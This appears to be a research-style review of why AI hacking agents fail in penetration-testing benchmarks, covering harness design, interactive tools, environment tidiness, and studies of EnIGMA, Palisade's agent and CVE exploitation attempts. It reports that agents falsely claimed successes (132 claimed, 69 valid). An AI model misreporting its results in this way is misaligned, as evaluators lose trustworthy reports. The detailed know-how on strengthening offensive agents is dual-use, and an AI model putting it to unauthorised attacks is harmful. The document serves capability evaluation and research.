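# Brittleness of AI hacking agents with interactive tools and unfamiliar environments

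## What a hacking agent is and what makes a test environment tidy

A hacking agent is a language model that runs commands on a computer in a loop to find and exploit security weaknesses. Companies and researchers build them largely for penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises an attack on it to find its weaknesses. AI developers and government institutes also use them to measure how much damage a new model could do if misused. They do most of this measuring in purpose-built environments.

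An agent can fail such a test without ever reaching the security problem. A program may wait for a keystroke that the agent never sends, a tool may be missing, or the target may run an older version of some software than the agent's script assumes. These failures may mean only that the agent has poor tools, which some engineering would fix. In that case, the benchmark score understates what the same model could do with better tools. But the model may instead have learned to break into a certain kind of laboratory environment and do much worse anywhere else, in which case the score overstates what it would do on a real network.

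### The loop, the harness and the shell

The model only produces text. Other software, called the harness, takes commands out of that text and runs them. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for programmers who connect the company's Claude models to a computer, describes one turn of this exchange. The model returns a block that names a command, and the programmer's application runs it in a shell, the text interface through which people type commands and read the output (Bash is a common one on Linux). The application sends whatever the command printed, including error messages, back to the model, which then either names another command or stops and writes an answer. A hard task can take a hundred or more turns. The full record of the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs in one attempt is called its trajectory.

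The model determines which command to run. The harness handles everything else, including the shell process, the time limit and the safety checks. It also controls how much text the model reads. Anthropic's sample code keeps the first 100 lines of a long output and replaces the rest with a note of the total length. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent in which a second language model condenses the history of the attempt to fit the main model's text limit. Two agents with the same model can therefore receive quite different information about the same machine. *ExploitBench* (2026) deliberately varies how much harness there is between the model and the target, using three arms.

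The attacking machine usually runs Kali Linux, a free version of Linux that comes with several hundred tools, configurations and scripts for security work. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) attributes its popularity among agent builders to those preinstalled tools. Many tool-calling systems give the model a formal list of each tool's parameters, but a plain shell does not, so the model has to supply the right options in the right form from memory or look them up in the manual. *KaliBench* (2026) tests whether a model can turn a request in ordinary English into a correct command line.

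### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the agent has to recover a hidden string, the flag, from a system whose designers planted a weakness for it to find. The format comes from competitions between people. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds, Ghanem (2025) explained that the format appeals to evaluators because a computer can grade an attempt by comparing two strings. Each challenge tends to test one skill, such as cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a survey of penetration-testing agents, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual setup as one service in one container (a sealed-off environment that shares its host's operating system). They conclude that such a test cannot support claims about planning a whole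 attack.

A known-CVE task replaces the invented puzzle with a flaw in real software. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue with one record for each vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. The designers install the vulnerable version and ask the agent to exploit it. They may also give the agent a lot of information. *ExploitBench* provides the patch that repaired the flaw, but no working demonstration of an attack. Such a task measures whether the agent can use knowledge of a flaw to break in, and is much less informative about whether it would have found the flaw unaided.

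A cyber range is larger. *Cyber Ranges*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines one as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnetworks and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent has to move from machine to machine and keep track of what it has learned. A large range can still be unrealistic. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the institute's ranges have no active defenders, defensive tooling or penalty for setting off an alert.

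The categories overlap in practice. In PACEbench, Liu and colleagues put flags on machines with real CVEs, partly to measure success the same way across very different flaws and partly to prevent an agent from passing by falsely claiming a break-in.

### Five kinds of trouble

An agent may understand a security problem perfectly well and still get stuck on something else. The trouble comes in roughly five kinds:

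- Interactive programs keep running and wait for further input. An agent opens a file in the text editor vim, and the basic shell tool that Anthropic describes offers no way to type into it.
- Long-running processes outlast the harness's patience. A scan of a large network needs twenty minutes, and the harness stops every command after thirty seconds.
- Unexpected output misleads. A website answers a request for a page that does not exist with the code for success and a copy of its home page, and the agent concludes that the page is real.
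- Version mismatches and missing tools break commands that worked elsewhere. The agent calls a familiar program and the shell returns "command not found".
- Non-standard configurations put things in unusual places. An administrator has moved a web server from port 80, the numbered channel where browsers expect it, to port 8081.

None of these is a defence, and an experienced person would usually get past any of them in minutes. The agent has difficulty because its only evidence is the text that comes back. An empty reply looks the same whether the tool crashed or ran correctly and found nothing.

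### What makes an environment tidy

A tidy environment spares the agent most of this. The tools are already installed, the prompt names the target, and a solution is certain to exist. Few other services run nearby to distract the agent. The machines are stable, so every attempt starts from the same state, and no defender responds to the agent's actions. Benchmark builders have good reasons for each of these properties, so many benchmarks share them.

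Preinstalled tools keep a test of exploitation from becoming a test of software installation. Each *ExploitBench* container comes with debuggers, build tools and several ready-made builds of the target program. Naming the target serves a similar purpose. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), a CTF benchmark, gives the target's network address and the format of the flag in the prompt. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) varies how much of this kind of help the agent gets. At the lowest level of its web tasks, the agent gets only the application's address. At the next level it also learns which pages are vulnerable, and at the top level it learns the type of flaw on each page. The middle level makes it possible to distinguish an agent that cannot find the weak spot from one that finds it but cannot exploit it, which a failure alone would not show.

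PACEbench uses the term "presumption of guilt" for the guarantee that a solution exists, which lets the agent assume that the machine in front of it is vulnerable. This guarantee helps evaluators interpret failure. If nobody knows whether a flaw exists, an agent that finds nothing may be incompetent or may be right. Difficulty is also easier to state when a flaw is planted or documented, because the builder knows it from the start. *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from the testing company Irregular, uses real phones, databases and network services in which the company planted no flaws, so Irregular must estimate the difficulty of each challenge beforehand and correct the estimate after the runs. The drawback of a documented flaw is that the public can read about it, so a model that succeeds may have reasoned its way to the answer or recalled part of it, and the score does not distinguish the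 two.

Ghanem describes the typical CTF challenge as at most a handful of containers on a flat network, where each can reach all the others, with almost no red herrings. Challenges are built this way partly because of cost and partly because the format comes from competitions, whose designers avoid long, fruitless reconnaissance so as not to bore players. Ghanem regards this tedious work as one of the most informative things to test a model on. Some newer benchmarks do include distractions. PACEbench has scenarios that mix vulnerable machines with fully patched installations of ordinary applications such as WordPress, and the agent isn't told how many vulnerabilities there are.

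Evaluators need a test environment to be stable above all. If one agent crashes a service or leaves behind a way in, the next agent faces a different task, and their scores aren't comparable. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* therefore begins each attempt from a clean snapshot of the Kali machine, and the software behind AgentCyberRange resets the targets between runs. A human defender would make the environment less stable, since no defender reacts identically twice. Automated monitoring would avoid this problem, but it takes skill to set up realistically, and Ghanem suspects that the people with that skill are busy protecting real networks.

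A benchmark can drop some of these properties and keep others. FrontierCyber has no planted flaw or prescribed path, but it sets the agent's starting position and tools in advance and begins every run from the same configuration. Calling a benchmark "realistic" is therefore not very informative unless readers know which of these properties its builders removed.

### Telling a tooling gap from a generalization limit

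A tooling gap is a failure that can be fixed by improving the tools or the harness, without changing the model. A generalization limit is a failure that appears when the environment changes, even though the agent needs the same skill and has the same tools.

It is hard to tell from a trajectory alone which of these two classes a failure belongs to. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, sorted agent failures by how fixable they seemed with better tools and prompting, but called its guidelines reasoned guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment. It warned that testers will underrate a model if they miss an easily fixable failure and overrate it if they excuse a real limitation as a technicality. AISI similarly cautions that trajectories from its cyber ranges do not, on their own, show whether an agent stalled because it lacked the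 security skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

Experiments can do better if one changes only the tools, another only the model, and a third only the environment.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each solve 40 of 100 tasks in a tidy environment. An altered version of that environment has the same weaknesses, which take the same skill to exploit, but it uses different ports and directory names and runs a few extra harmless services. The numbers in this example are invented.

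| What changes | Tasks solved, agent A (invented) | Tasks solved, agent B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| Better tools, same model | 70 | 43 |
| Newer model, same tools | 65 | 65 |
| Altered environment, same model and tools | 38 | 15 |

Agent A has a tooling gap. Better tools remove 30 of its 60 failures, while it loses only two successes in the altered environment. That loss is too small to distinguish from chance, since random variation alone can produce a standard deviation of almost five tasks for a score near 40 out of 100. Agent B has a generalization limit, because it gains almost nothing from better tools and loses 25 of its 40 successes in the altered environment. This evidence doesn't place the 30 tasks that agent A still fails with better tools in either category. The model may not know how to exploit the flaws in those tasks.

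The newer model scores 65 in both columns, and that row alone is not enough to tell the two agents apart. A newer model may know more, and might write a short script to replace a missing scanner. It may plan better, and drop a line of attack that an older model would have repeated until its budget ran out. Or it may have trained on environments similar to the test. The last possibility is plausible because *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* is about training agents on CTF-style tasks, and competitors have long posted their solutions to public challenges online. Peng and colleagues list countermeasures that benchmark builders have tried, including using only recent challenges, commissioning new ones and removing identifying names from the target software. They judge that these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

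Running the newer model in the altered environment as well would help explain its gain. If the score of agent B's successor falls from 65 to 62, the improvement carries over to new surroundings. If it falls to 30, much of the gain depended on the original test environment.

The test has weak points. The altered environment must demand the same skill, which is hard to arrange. Irregular points out that enabling one service or changing one setting can open or close a path, so a careful builder would check that the original solution still works after the change. The improved tools also must not contain the answer. A tool that comes with a finished exploit supplies security knowledge, so it would be misleading to credit the result to a better interface. Finally, the two explanations can be hard to separate. If agent B's old scanner only checked the usual ports, the scanner might have caused agent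 B's drop from 40 to 15. Giving agent B the better tools in the altered environment would show whether it can solve the lost tasks again.

A full comparison of two models, two sets of tools and two environments takes eight combinations, or 800 attempts for 100 tasks, even without repeat runs to average out luck. Evaluators rarely have results for every combination. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) similarly organises its evaluations of coding, web, science and customer-service agents by model, scaffold (another word for the harness) and benchmark, although a second benchmark is a different set of tasks rather than the same tasks in a new environment. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a later version of those data, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Many of the possible combinations are missing because agent runs are expensive, and the analysis can only partly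 separate the effects of model, scaffold and benchmark.

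## EnIGMA and the problem of interactive and long-running programs

Interactive programs and long-running processes both cause problems for agents when the harness runs one command and waits for it to end before returning the output to the model. This kind of blocking call is the simplest way to connect a model to a shell, and it works for a command that lists files. But a debugger ends only when its user quits, and a scan may take longer than the harness allows.

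In September 2024, Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues posted EnIGMA, a hacking agent with special tools for interactive programs. By December, Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, had solved a larger share of one of the benchmarks used to test EnIGMA, using an agent that it barred from running interactive programs. The two results support different conclusions about how much engineering it takes to find out what a model can do.

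### One debugger session, with and without a blocking call

A debugger runs another program and can pause it partway, so that its user can look at the values in memory. Suppose an agent has to find out why a small program adds up a shopping list of 5, 4 and 3 euros and prints 7 instead of 12. The agent plans to pause the program at line 8, where it adds each price to the total. Under a blocking call with a thirty-second limit, the attempt goes like this:

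1. The agent names a command that starts the debugger on the program.
2. The debugger loads the program, prints a prompt and waits for an instruction.
3. The harness waits for the debugger to end, so each is now waiting for the other.
4. After thirty seconds the harness kills the debugger and reports a timeout. The agent may not even see the prompt.
5. The agent sends its next instruction, to pause at line 8. The debugger no longer exists, so the instruction goes to the shell, which replies that it knows no such command.

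Some harnesses give the debugger an empty input instead, so it has nothing to read and quits at once. This is faster but no more useful to the agent. Either way, everything the debugger held in memory is lost.

In a session that stays open, the same plan works:

1. The agent starts the debugger. The harness returns as soon as the prompt appears and keeps the process alive.
2. The agent asks for a pause at line 8, and the debugger confirms it.
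3. The agent runs the program, which stops at line 8 for the first time. The agent asks for the price that the program is about to add and gets 4.
4. The first price on the list is 5, so the loop has skipped it. The agent asks for the loop's counter, which is 1 and should be 0.
5. The agent quits the debugger and corrects the counter.

The agent thought to check the counter only because the price was wrong. With a blocking call, there would have been no paused program left to inspect by then.

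Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Linglong Agent Service*, measured this failure using their software, which lets an agent use tools on other machines. They replaced the agent with fixed scripts so that the results did not depend on a model's skill. With a separate call for each step, the scripts failed all four trials of every task that kept its state inside a running process, such as an interpreter, a debugger or an open database session. They also failed when a working directory or a setting had to carry over from one call to the next. They passed every task whose state survived in a file, in a database or behind a listening port. In two of the failures, no tool reported an error, even though one task left its file in the wrong folder and another left an empty file.

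Four trials per task is very few, but chance explains little of the outcome, because a process's state is lost when it ends. Agents completed the same tasks in a terminal that stayed open, so the gap clearly comes from the tools.

With an open session, the harness can no longer wait for the program to end, so it needs another sign that a step is complete, usually the prompt. In Zhang and Jiang's tests, a six-step debugger session took about 2.5 seconds when the software had to detect the end of each step itself, and about half a second when they told it which prompt to expect. If the harness doesn't recognise the screen, it waits out the whole time limit. Remote logins are especially difficult because nobody can be sure beforehand what the other machine's prompt will look like.

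The failure on one chain of nested logins was more serious than a few wasted seconds. All eight trials wrote their file on the wrong machine, even though every check made from inside the session passed: the expected text was on the screen, the file had the right contents and the prompt looked normal. The researchers had also added a one-line command to identify the machine the session was on, but the wrong interpreter responded to it. A hacking agent that moves from machine to machine could make the same mistake and then spend an hour reasoning about the wrong computer.

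### Scans, background jobs and listeners

A long-running process needs no further input, but a blocking call still can't return until the process finishes. Suppose that a scan takes 12 minutes and the harness stops every command after 5. The table also covers a listener, a program that waits for another machine to connect to it. The times are invented.

| Minute | Scan as a blocking call | Scan in the background | Listener in its own session |
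|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts the scan and can do nothing else | The agent starts the scan, sends its output to a file and gets the shell back | The agent opens a second session and starts the listener there |
| 2 | The scan is still running | The agent reads the target's web pages | In the main shell, the agent does something that should make the other machine connect |
| 5 | The harness kills the scan and reports a timeout | The agent checks the file, and the scan is about 40% done | The agent checks the second session and finds no connection |
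| 6 | The agent starts the same scan again | The agent goes back to the web pages | The connection arrives |
| 11 | The harness kills the second scan | The agent checks again, and the scan is about 90% done | The agent is working on the other machine |
| 12 | The agent has no results | The scan ends and the agent reads the results | The agent is still working there |

A longer time limit would let the blocking scan finish, but it wouldn't help with a listener in a blocking call. The listener waits for a connection that the agent has to trigger from elsewhere, and the agent can't act until the listener ends. The agent needs a second session to trigger the connection. *AutoPentest* (2025), a penetration-testing agent, therefore has three separate tools: shells that start afresh for each command, a shell that persists, and a listener that lets the agent run commands on the remote machine once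 it has connected.

An agent that runs jobs in the background has to remember which ones are running, where each one writes its output, when it started them and why. It can easily lose this information because many harnesses cut old turns from the history to save space, and the turn in which the agent started a job may be among the first removed.

The agent also has to decide when to wait, when to check and when to give up. Waiting makes sense if the next step depends on the result and the job is making progress. Otherwise the agent can do something else and check now and then, though every check uses a turn. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave its hacking agents 40 turns per challenge. An agent that checked a 12-minute scan every thirty seconds would use 24 of them on checks. Deciding when to give up is hardest, because a hung job looks the same as one that is working quietly.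 An agent that sees no new output for a while should use the operating system to check whether the process still exists and is using the processor before killing it.

### EnIGMA's tools and what they added

EnIGMA follows the design of SWE-agent, an agent for repairing software. It keeps an ordinary shell and adds one set of commands for a debugger and another for connecting to a remote server. The model starts a session with one command and uses others to send instructions one at a time. Each call returns once the program has responded. The session runs in parallel with the main shell, so the agent can leave a program paused in the debugger, write a short script in the main shell to work out what to send next, and then return to the debugger.

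Security tools, especially decompilers, which turn compiled programs back into readable code, also print a lot of text. EnIGMA has two kinds of summarizer to handle long outputs. The simple one saves the output to a file and opens it in a viewer that shows part of it at a time. The other sends the output to a second language model, which summarizes it for the main model.

EnIGMA was tested on 390 challenges from four benchmarks: 200 from university-level competitions (NYU CTF Bench), 100 at high-school level (InterCode-CTF), 40 from professional competitions (Cybench), and 50 from the training platform HackTheBox. It solved 72 of the 100 InterCode-CTF challenges, while GPT-4 had solved 40 using the benchmark's own agent. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 under a title stating that interactive tools "substantially assist" agents in finding security vulnerabilities.

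How much of the gain came from interactive tools is less clear. Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *D-CIPHER*, compared EnIGMA with the standard agent for NYU CTF Bench, which has no interactive tools. These are the percentages of challenges solved:

| Model | Agent | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | HackTheBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Standard | 13.0 | 15.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 13.5 | 20.0 | 26.0 |
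| GPT-4o | Standard | 6.0 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | EnIGMA | 9.5 | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Standard | 6.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | EnIGMA | 7.0 | 17.5 | 18.4 |

EnIGMA is ahead in most of the nine comparisons, but usually by a small margin, and it is well behind on HackTheBox with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A difference of five percentage points on Cybench is two challenges. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to EnIGMA because Udeshi and colleagues took its scores from the original paper but reran the standard agent on updated versions of the models. EnIGMA has summarizers and worked examples in its prompt as well as interactive tools, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

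The results by category fit the mechanism better than the totals do. A debugger and a live connection should help most in binary exploitation, where the agent attacks a flaw in a compiled program. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on NYU CTF Bench, the standard agent solved 7.7% of these challenges and EnIGMA solved 18.0%, or roughly three challenges against seven. In reverse engineering, where the agent has to work out what a program does and can often do so by reading, EnIGMA did slightly worse than the standard agent (17.7% against 21.6%).

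Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, came closer to a direct test. When they replicated earlier agents, they found that netcat, a simple program for exchanging data with a server, returned nothing to the model until the connection had ended, so the agent couldn't try an input and read the reply. Their own agent, CTFAgent, has separate functions for opening a connection, sending a line and immediately returning the reply, and closing the connection.

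CTFAgent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 73 challenges on InterCode-CTF and 18 on NYU CTF Bench. When Ji and colleagues removed the module that contained its functions for live sessions, the scores fell to 61 and 8. But the module also contained hints about common mistakes and a commercial decompiler, which they had chosen because the free one produced code that was hard to read. On InterCode-CTF, the agent lost both of its binary exploitation successes, one in cryptography, and three each in reverse engineering, forensics and the miscellaneous category. Forensics challenges mostly consist of files to examine, so the lack of live connections probably doesn't explain the forensics losses. The drops of 12 and 10 challenges should therefore be read as an upper limit on what the live sessions contributed, and each figure comes from a single run.

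Most of CTFAgent's remaining failures on InterCode-CTF, 23 of them, came when the agent ran out of its 30 turns. Ji and colleagues suspect that the interactive tools contributed, because they returned output in many small portions and each portion used up a turn.

### Palisade's agent without interactive programs

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach and barred their agent from using interactive tools, including text editors such as vim. The agent, built at Palisade Research, edited files with one-line commands instead. It ran on Kali Linux with extra packages that had been called in earlier attempts but were not installed. GPT-4o wrote down its reasoning before each command, and a stronger model, o1-preview, drew up a plan partway through. The agent solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks (95%), and Turtayev and colleagues concluded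 that interactive tools are "not necessary for strong performance".

For InterCode-CTF, that conclusion holds up fairly well. The Palisade team dropped 15 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, but even if all 15 counted as failures, its agent would score 81, still above EnIGMA's 72. A more serious difference is that the Palisade agent had up to five attempts at each task. The models may also have seen some of the tasks in training, since the agent occasionally guessed flags from other challenges. Turtayev and colleagues investigated this but couldn't determine whether they had.

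The conclusion doesn't extend far beyond that benchmark, because the agent was working without interactive tools on tasks that hardly needed them. InterCode-CTF is at high-school level, and the agent often solved a task in one or two turns, so there was little need for long debugging sessions. Twelve of the dropped tasks needed internet resources that were no longer available, and some of those tasks would probably have tested a live connection. Only one of the full benchmark's four binary exploitation tasks remained.

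Turtayev and colleagues also changed one feature of their agent at a time. Cutting the time limit for commands from five minutes to ten seconds reduced the score from 81 to 78, as did leaving out the extra packages, but differences of three tasks could easily be chance. The largest loss from a change to the harness came when the agent went back to InterCode's original way of extracting commands from the model's text instead of using a fixed output format. It then solved only 73. Palisade's result is also evidence of a tooling gap, and it suggests that simple repairs closed most of that gap on easy challenges.

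### When a script can replace a live session

An agent without an interactive debugger can still use a debugger by writing the commands to a file and running them all in one call, which ends by itself. In the shopping-list example, a script could print the price and the counter on every pass through the loop, and the agent would find the mistake in the output. This is often the better method. When Zhang and Jiang ran one debugger sequence both ways, the script took 29 milliseconds and the live session took 573.

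A script works if the agent can specify in advance how to handle each possible reply, even if it doesn't know which one it will get. For example, if a server sends a different number on each connection and expects its square, a three-line program can read the number, square it and send back the result. Competitors in CTF events routinely write such programs.

When an agent can't foresee what it will need, it can often replay the interaction. It runs a short script, reads the output, adds a line and runs the longer script from the beginning. This works well when the program starts quickly and behaves the same way every time. It is impractical when the starting point is hard to reach again, for instance because a login accepts each code only once, the server blocks an address after a few connections, or getting there took twenty minutes of work. The agent then has to keep the connection open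 while it reads a reply and thinks about it.

Benchmarks seem to contain few such situations. Udeshi and colleagues deliberately gave their agent, D-CIPHER, no interactive tools, and divided the work between a planner and several executors. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 19.0% of NYU CTF Bench, 22.5% of Cybench and 44.0% of the HackTheBox set. It solved more than EnIGMA on all three, though again with an updated version of the model.

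Even EnIGMA's advantage in binary exploitation looks fragile. One version of D-CIPHER solved 28.2% of those challenges, compared with EnIGMA's 18.0%. Another version, which differed only in having an extra agent to write the opening prompt, solved 12.8%. If a component unrelated to debugging can reduce the number solved from about eleven to about five, EnIGMA's lead of four challenges over the standard agent is weak evidence that debuggers help.

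To do without interactive tools, a model must recognise an interactive program before starting it. Udeshi and colleagues saw Gemini 1.5 Flash fail at this when it opened radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, without giving it a script, and then tried to run the tool's internal commands as if the session were still open. Researchers now try to train or instruct models out of such behaviour. Zhuo and colleagues generated practice material in which one model played a CTF contestant, and they told it to avoid interactive actions that a simple harness couldn't handle. *Endless Terminals* (2026), a project that trains agents on terminal tasks, keeps a live shell open but still instructs the agent to choose options that stop commands from prompting for input. A model that learns to avoid interaction should stall less often, but it may also get little practice with live sessions, which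 would matter on the occasional task that requires one.

### Sessions in current harnesses

The EnIGMA and Palisade results are dated. Both used models that are now several generations old, and the question of how to get a model to solve high-school puzzles is settled. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that many people with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 could not solve the harder CTF challenges in its experiments. People without any security expertise can now solve all of them with agents such as Claude Code, a general programming agent with no special hacking tools.

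Harness builders, meanwhile, have mostly accepted that commands don't always end on time. They differ over who decides what happens next.

In some designs the harness decides when to stop a command. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that kills a command after 60 seconds without output or after 600 seconds in total. It would kill a scan that runs for more than a minute before printing any results. To avoid killing healthy programs, the harness makes Python print its output immediately and automatically answers yes when certain package installers ask for confirmation. It runs background commands in a pseudo-terminal, which imitates a real terminal closely enough for interactive programs to work.

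Other designs leave more decisions about long-running commands to the model. The shell in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) has a soft limit of ten seconds, after which the model can interrupt the command or let it continue. The description of a shell tool in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) includes instructions to run long commands in the background, send their output to a file and look at the file later. A second version of the tool lets the model set the time limit for each command.

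*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) removes blocking entirely. Its agent has separate tools for typing into a terminal, reading the screen and opening another terminal, and none of them waits for a command to finish. The paper warns that an unchanged screen doesn't mean a command is done. Terminus 2, the reference agent for Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of terminal tasks, uses tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open in the background. Some toolkits for hacking agents instead hide the shell from the model.

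EnIGMA needed special commands for a debugger and others for a server connection. A terminal that the agent can type into and read at any time handles both, along with remote logins, text editors and listeners. But with this non-blocking terminal, the model has to judge when a command has finished. The old harness's blocking call used to decide this, and its mistakes were crude and predictable. If the model judges badly, further improvements to the terminal won't help.

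Agents can now at least continue such work for hours. *Marathoner* (2026) describes a programming run that lasted 11.8 hours and used 1,273 tool calls, starting on a machine with no compilers or package managers installed.

### Command failures in recent terminal work

Clumsy use of the command line no longer seems to be a major obstacle in general terminal work. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, searched agents' records on four benchmarks for commands that failed because of bad syntax, a missing program, a wrong path, a lack of permission, or a malformed tool call. Their share rounded to 0.0% on all four. The agents still solved only 52.6% of the tasks on one of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1, so nearly half the attempts failed for some other reason.

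The search used fixed rules to match known kinds of error, so it could miss a command that hangs without producing one. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which derives categories of failure from agents' records, includes two for Terminal-Bench 2.0 that are easy to miss. In one, a job that trains a model stalls and the agent gets "no error message, just timeout". In the other, a command meant to manage a background service fails inside the container and the agent doesn't notice. Terminal-Bench's scoring wouldn't reveal either problem because, as *Failure as a Process* (2026) points out, its tests check only the final state of the machine and give no credit for the steps in between.

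Agents also seem to recover more easily from using a command incorrectly than from managing a running one badly. *ReTerm* (2026) trained an agent to recover from its own mistakes and sorted those mistakes on Terminal-Bench 2.0 into five types, including incorrect use of a command and poor management of time, turns or running processes. Even after the training, the agent recovered from at most 32% of the errors in every category except incorrect command use. A language model made these judgements, and people then checked them.

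### EnIGMA's harness with newer models

Researchers have kept using EnIGMA, including on known CVEs. Zhuo and colleagues built a revised version, EnIGMA+, which runs challenges in parallel, so an evaluation that used to take one to three days now takes under five hours. They replaced the budget of $3 per challenge with a 40-turn limit so that expensive models wouldn't get fewer turns. They also dropped the summarizer that used a second language model, because decompiled programs were sometimes too long for a model to read, and kept the simple summarizer. With EnIGMA+, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.3% of the challenges in three benchmarks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37.2%.

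Agents still got stuck even with interactive tools. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* used the model DeepSeek-V3 in EnIGMA+ to collect training data. Many attempts stalled, which the paper attributes to brittle attack strategies or a failure to find the right tools.

The ranking of EnIGMA and D-CIPHER also varies between studies. *CTFusion* (2026) ran both with the same three models and got the opposite order from Udeshi and colleagues. On NYU CTF Bench, EnIGMA averaged 16.30% and D-CIPHER 12.59%. In live competitions, EnIGMA scored 7.20% and D-CIPHER 5.30%. All of these differences are too small to justify choosing one harness over the other.

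*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) compares three harnesses running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same ten tasks. Each task was to find an input that crashes a real open-source program. OpenCode, a modern general programming agent, succeeded on all ten for $8.58 in total. EnIGMA succeeded on five for $21.06, and the agent that comes with Cybench succeeded on five for $49.34. All three environments had a debugger installed, but only EnIGMA had special commands for it.

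Ten tasks with one run each is a small sample, but a difference of five tasks with the same model is hard to dismiss. It seems to conflict with *TerminalWorld* (2026), which compared six leading terminal agents on tasks taken from recordings of people at work and found that the choice of agent mainly affected cost, not the best achievable score. The likely explanation is that all six agents were modern. Replacing a harness designed in 2024 with a current one can apparently double the number of tasks solved, though switching between current harnesses may change little.

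Lu and Chen examined 67 failed runs, most of them with EnIGMA or the Cybench agent and some with add-ons meant to save money. For each run, they divided one point among the obstacles the agent had met. Trouble with tool calls received 3.5 of the 67 points, and trouble with the environment and runtime received 11. Understanding the code and working out how to trigger the flaw together received 46. Judging by these figures, better tools would seem to help little, which is puzzling at first because no run with OpenCode failed.

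Both findings can be right if a poor harness causes failures that look like poor reasoning. EnIGMA and the Cybench agent cut off old history when it gets too long. Lu and Chen suggest that this may discard useful context and force the agent to repeat its analysis, though they didn't test it separately. An agent that has lost its notes on how the program reads its input will struggle to work out how to crash it, and in the record this will look like trouble with the security problem. Of the 50 runs with EnIGMA, 17 ended without an observed test of a candidate input. It is impossible to tell from the records how many of those agents would have got further if the harness had kept what they had already learned.

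## Missing tools and mismatched versions in 360 exploitation attempts

A missing tool usually produces an error message, so it should be easier to spot in an agent's records than a command that hangs. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, read the complete records of 360 attempts to exploit known flaws and noted every kind of problem in the failed ones. In more than half of the failed attempts, the agent had wrongly assumed that some program, library or file was available. It is less clear how many failed because of that assumption.

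### Twenty known flaws and three agents

Yu and colleagues set up 20 targets, each with one flaw from the CVE catalogue. The flaws date from 2014 to 2023 and are mostly in web software. The agent received the target's address, the CVE number and a concrete goal, such as reading a certain file, but no source code or configuration details. This environment is still fairly simple, because the agent knows which machine to attack and which flaw to look for. But the CVE number only identifies a flaw in a product, and the agent has to work out how to reach it on this particular machine.

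The researchers tested three agents:

- PentestGPT uses three sessions with a language model to plan the attack, write the commands and condense the output. A person runs the commands and returns the results.
- PentestAgent runs its own shell commands and keeps notes. It is an open-source project that shares only its name with the research system in *PentestAgent* (2024).
- EnIGMA also runs its own commands, and can keep debugger and server sessions open.

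Each agent attempted every task three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1. Yu and colleagues audited all records by hand because the agents' reports were unreliable. The agents reported 132 successes, but only 69 were valid. A valid success required output that the target had produced through the designated flaw. The researchers also divided each task into four to nine milestones to measure how far failed attempts got.

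| Agent | Model | Successful attempts, of 60 | Tasks solved within three attempts, of 20 | Average share of milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 (15%) | 42.3% |
| PentestGPT | GPT-5.1 | 15 | 7 (35%) | 56.5% |
| PentestAgent | GPT-4.1 | 6 | 5 (25%) | 47.2% |
| PentestAgent | GPT-5.1 | 19 | 10 (50%) | 60.1% |
| EnIGMA | GPT-4.1 | 13 | 9 (45%) | 44.4% |
| EnIGMA | GPT-5.1 | 12 | 9 (45%) | 43.4% |

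Even the best combination, PentestAgent with GPT-5.1, solved only half of the tasks within three attempts.

### Nine causes, usually several at once

To explain the 291 failures, two of the researchers independently read a sample of 60 and wrote down the patterns they saw. They settled on nine causes in four groups and then labelled every failed attempt with all the causes that applied. (*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) has a different taxonomy, which separates tractable failures from harder ones.)

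| Group | What went wrong | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The agent tied the flaw to the wrong product, address or precondition | 42.6% |
| Knowledge | It recognised the flaw but couldn't build a working exploit | 80.8% |
| Planning | It drifted into side tasks | 56.0% |
| Planning | It repeated a failed action within the attempt | 66.7% |
| Planning | It repeated a mistake from an earlier attempt | 35.7% |
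| Execution | It used a relevant tool incorrectly | 39.9% |
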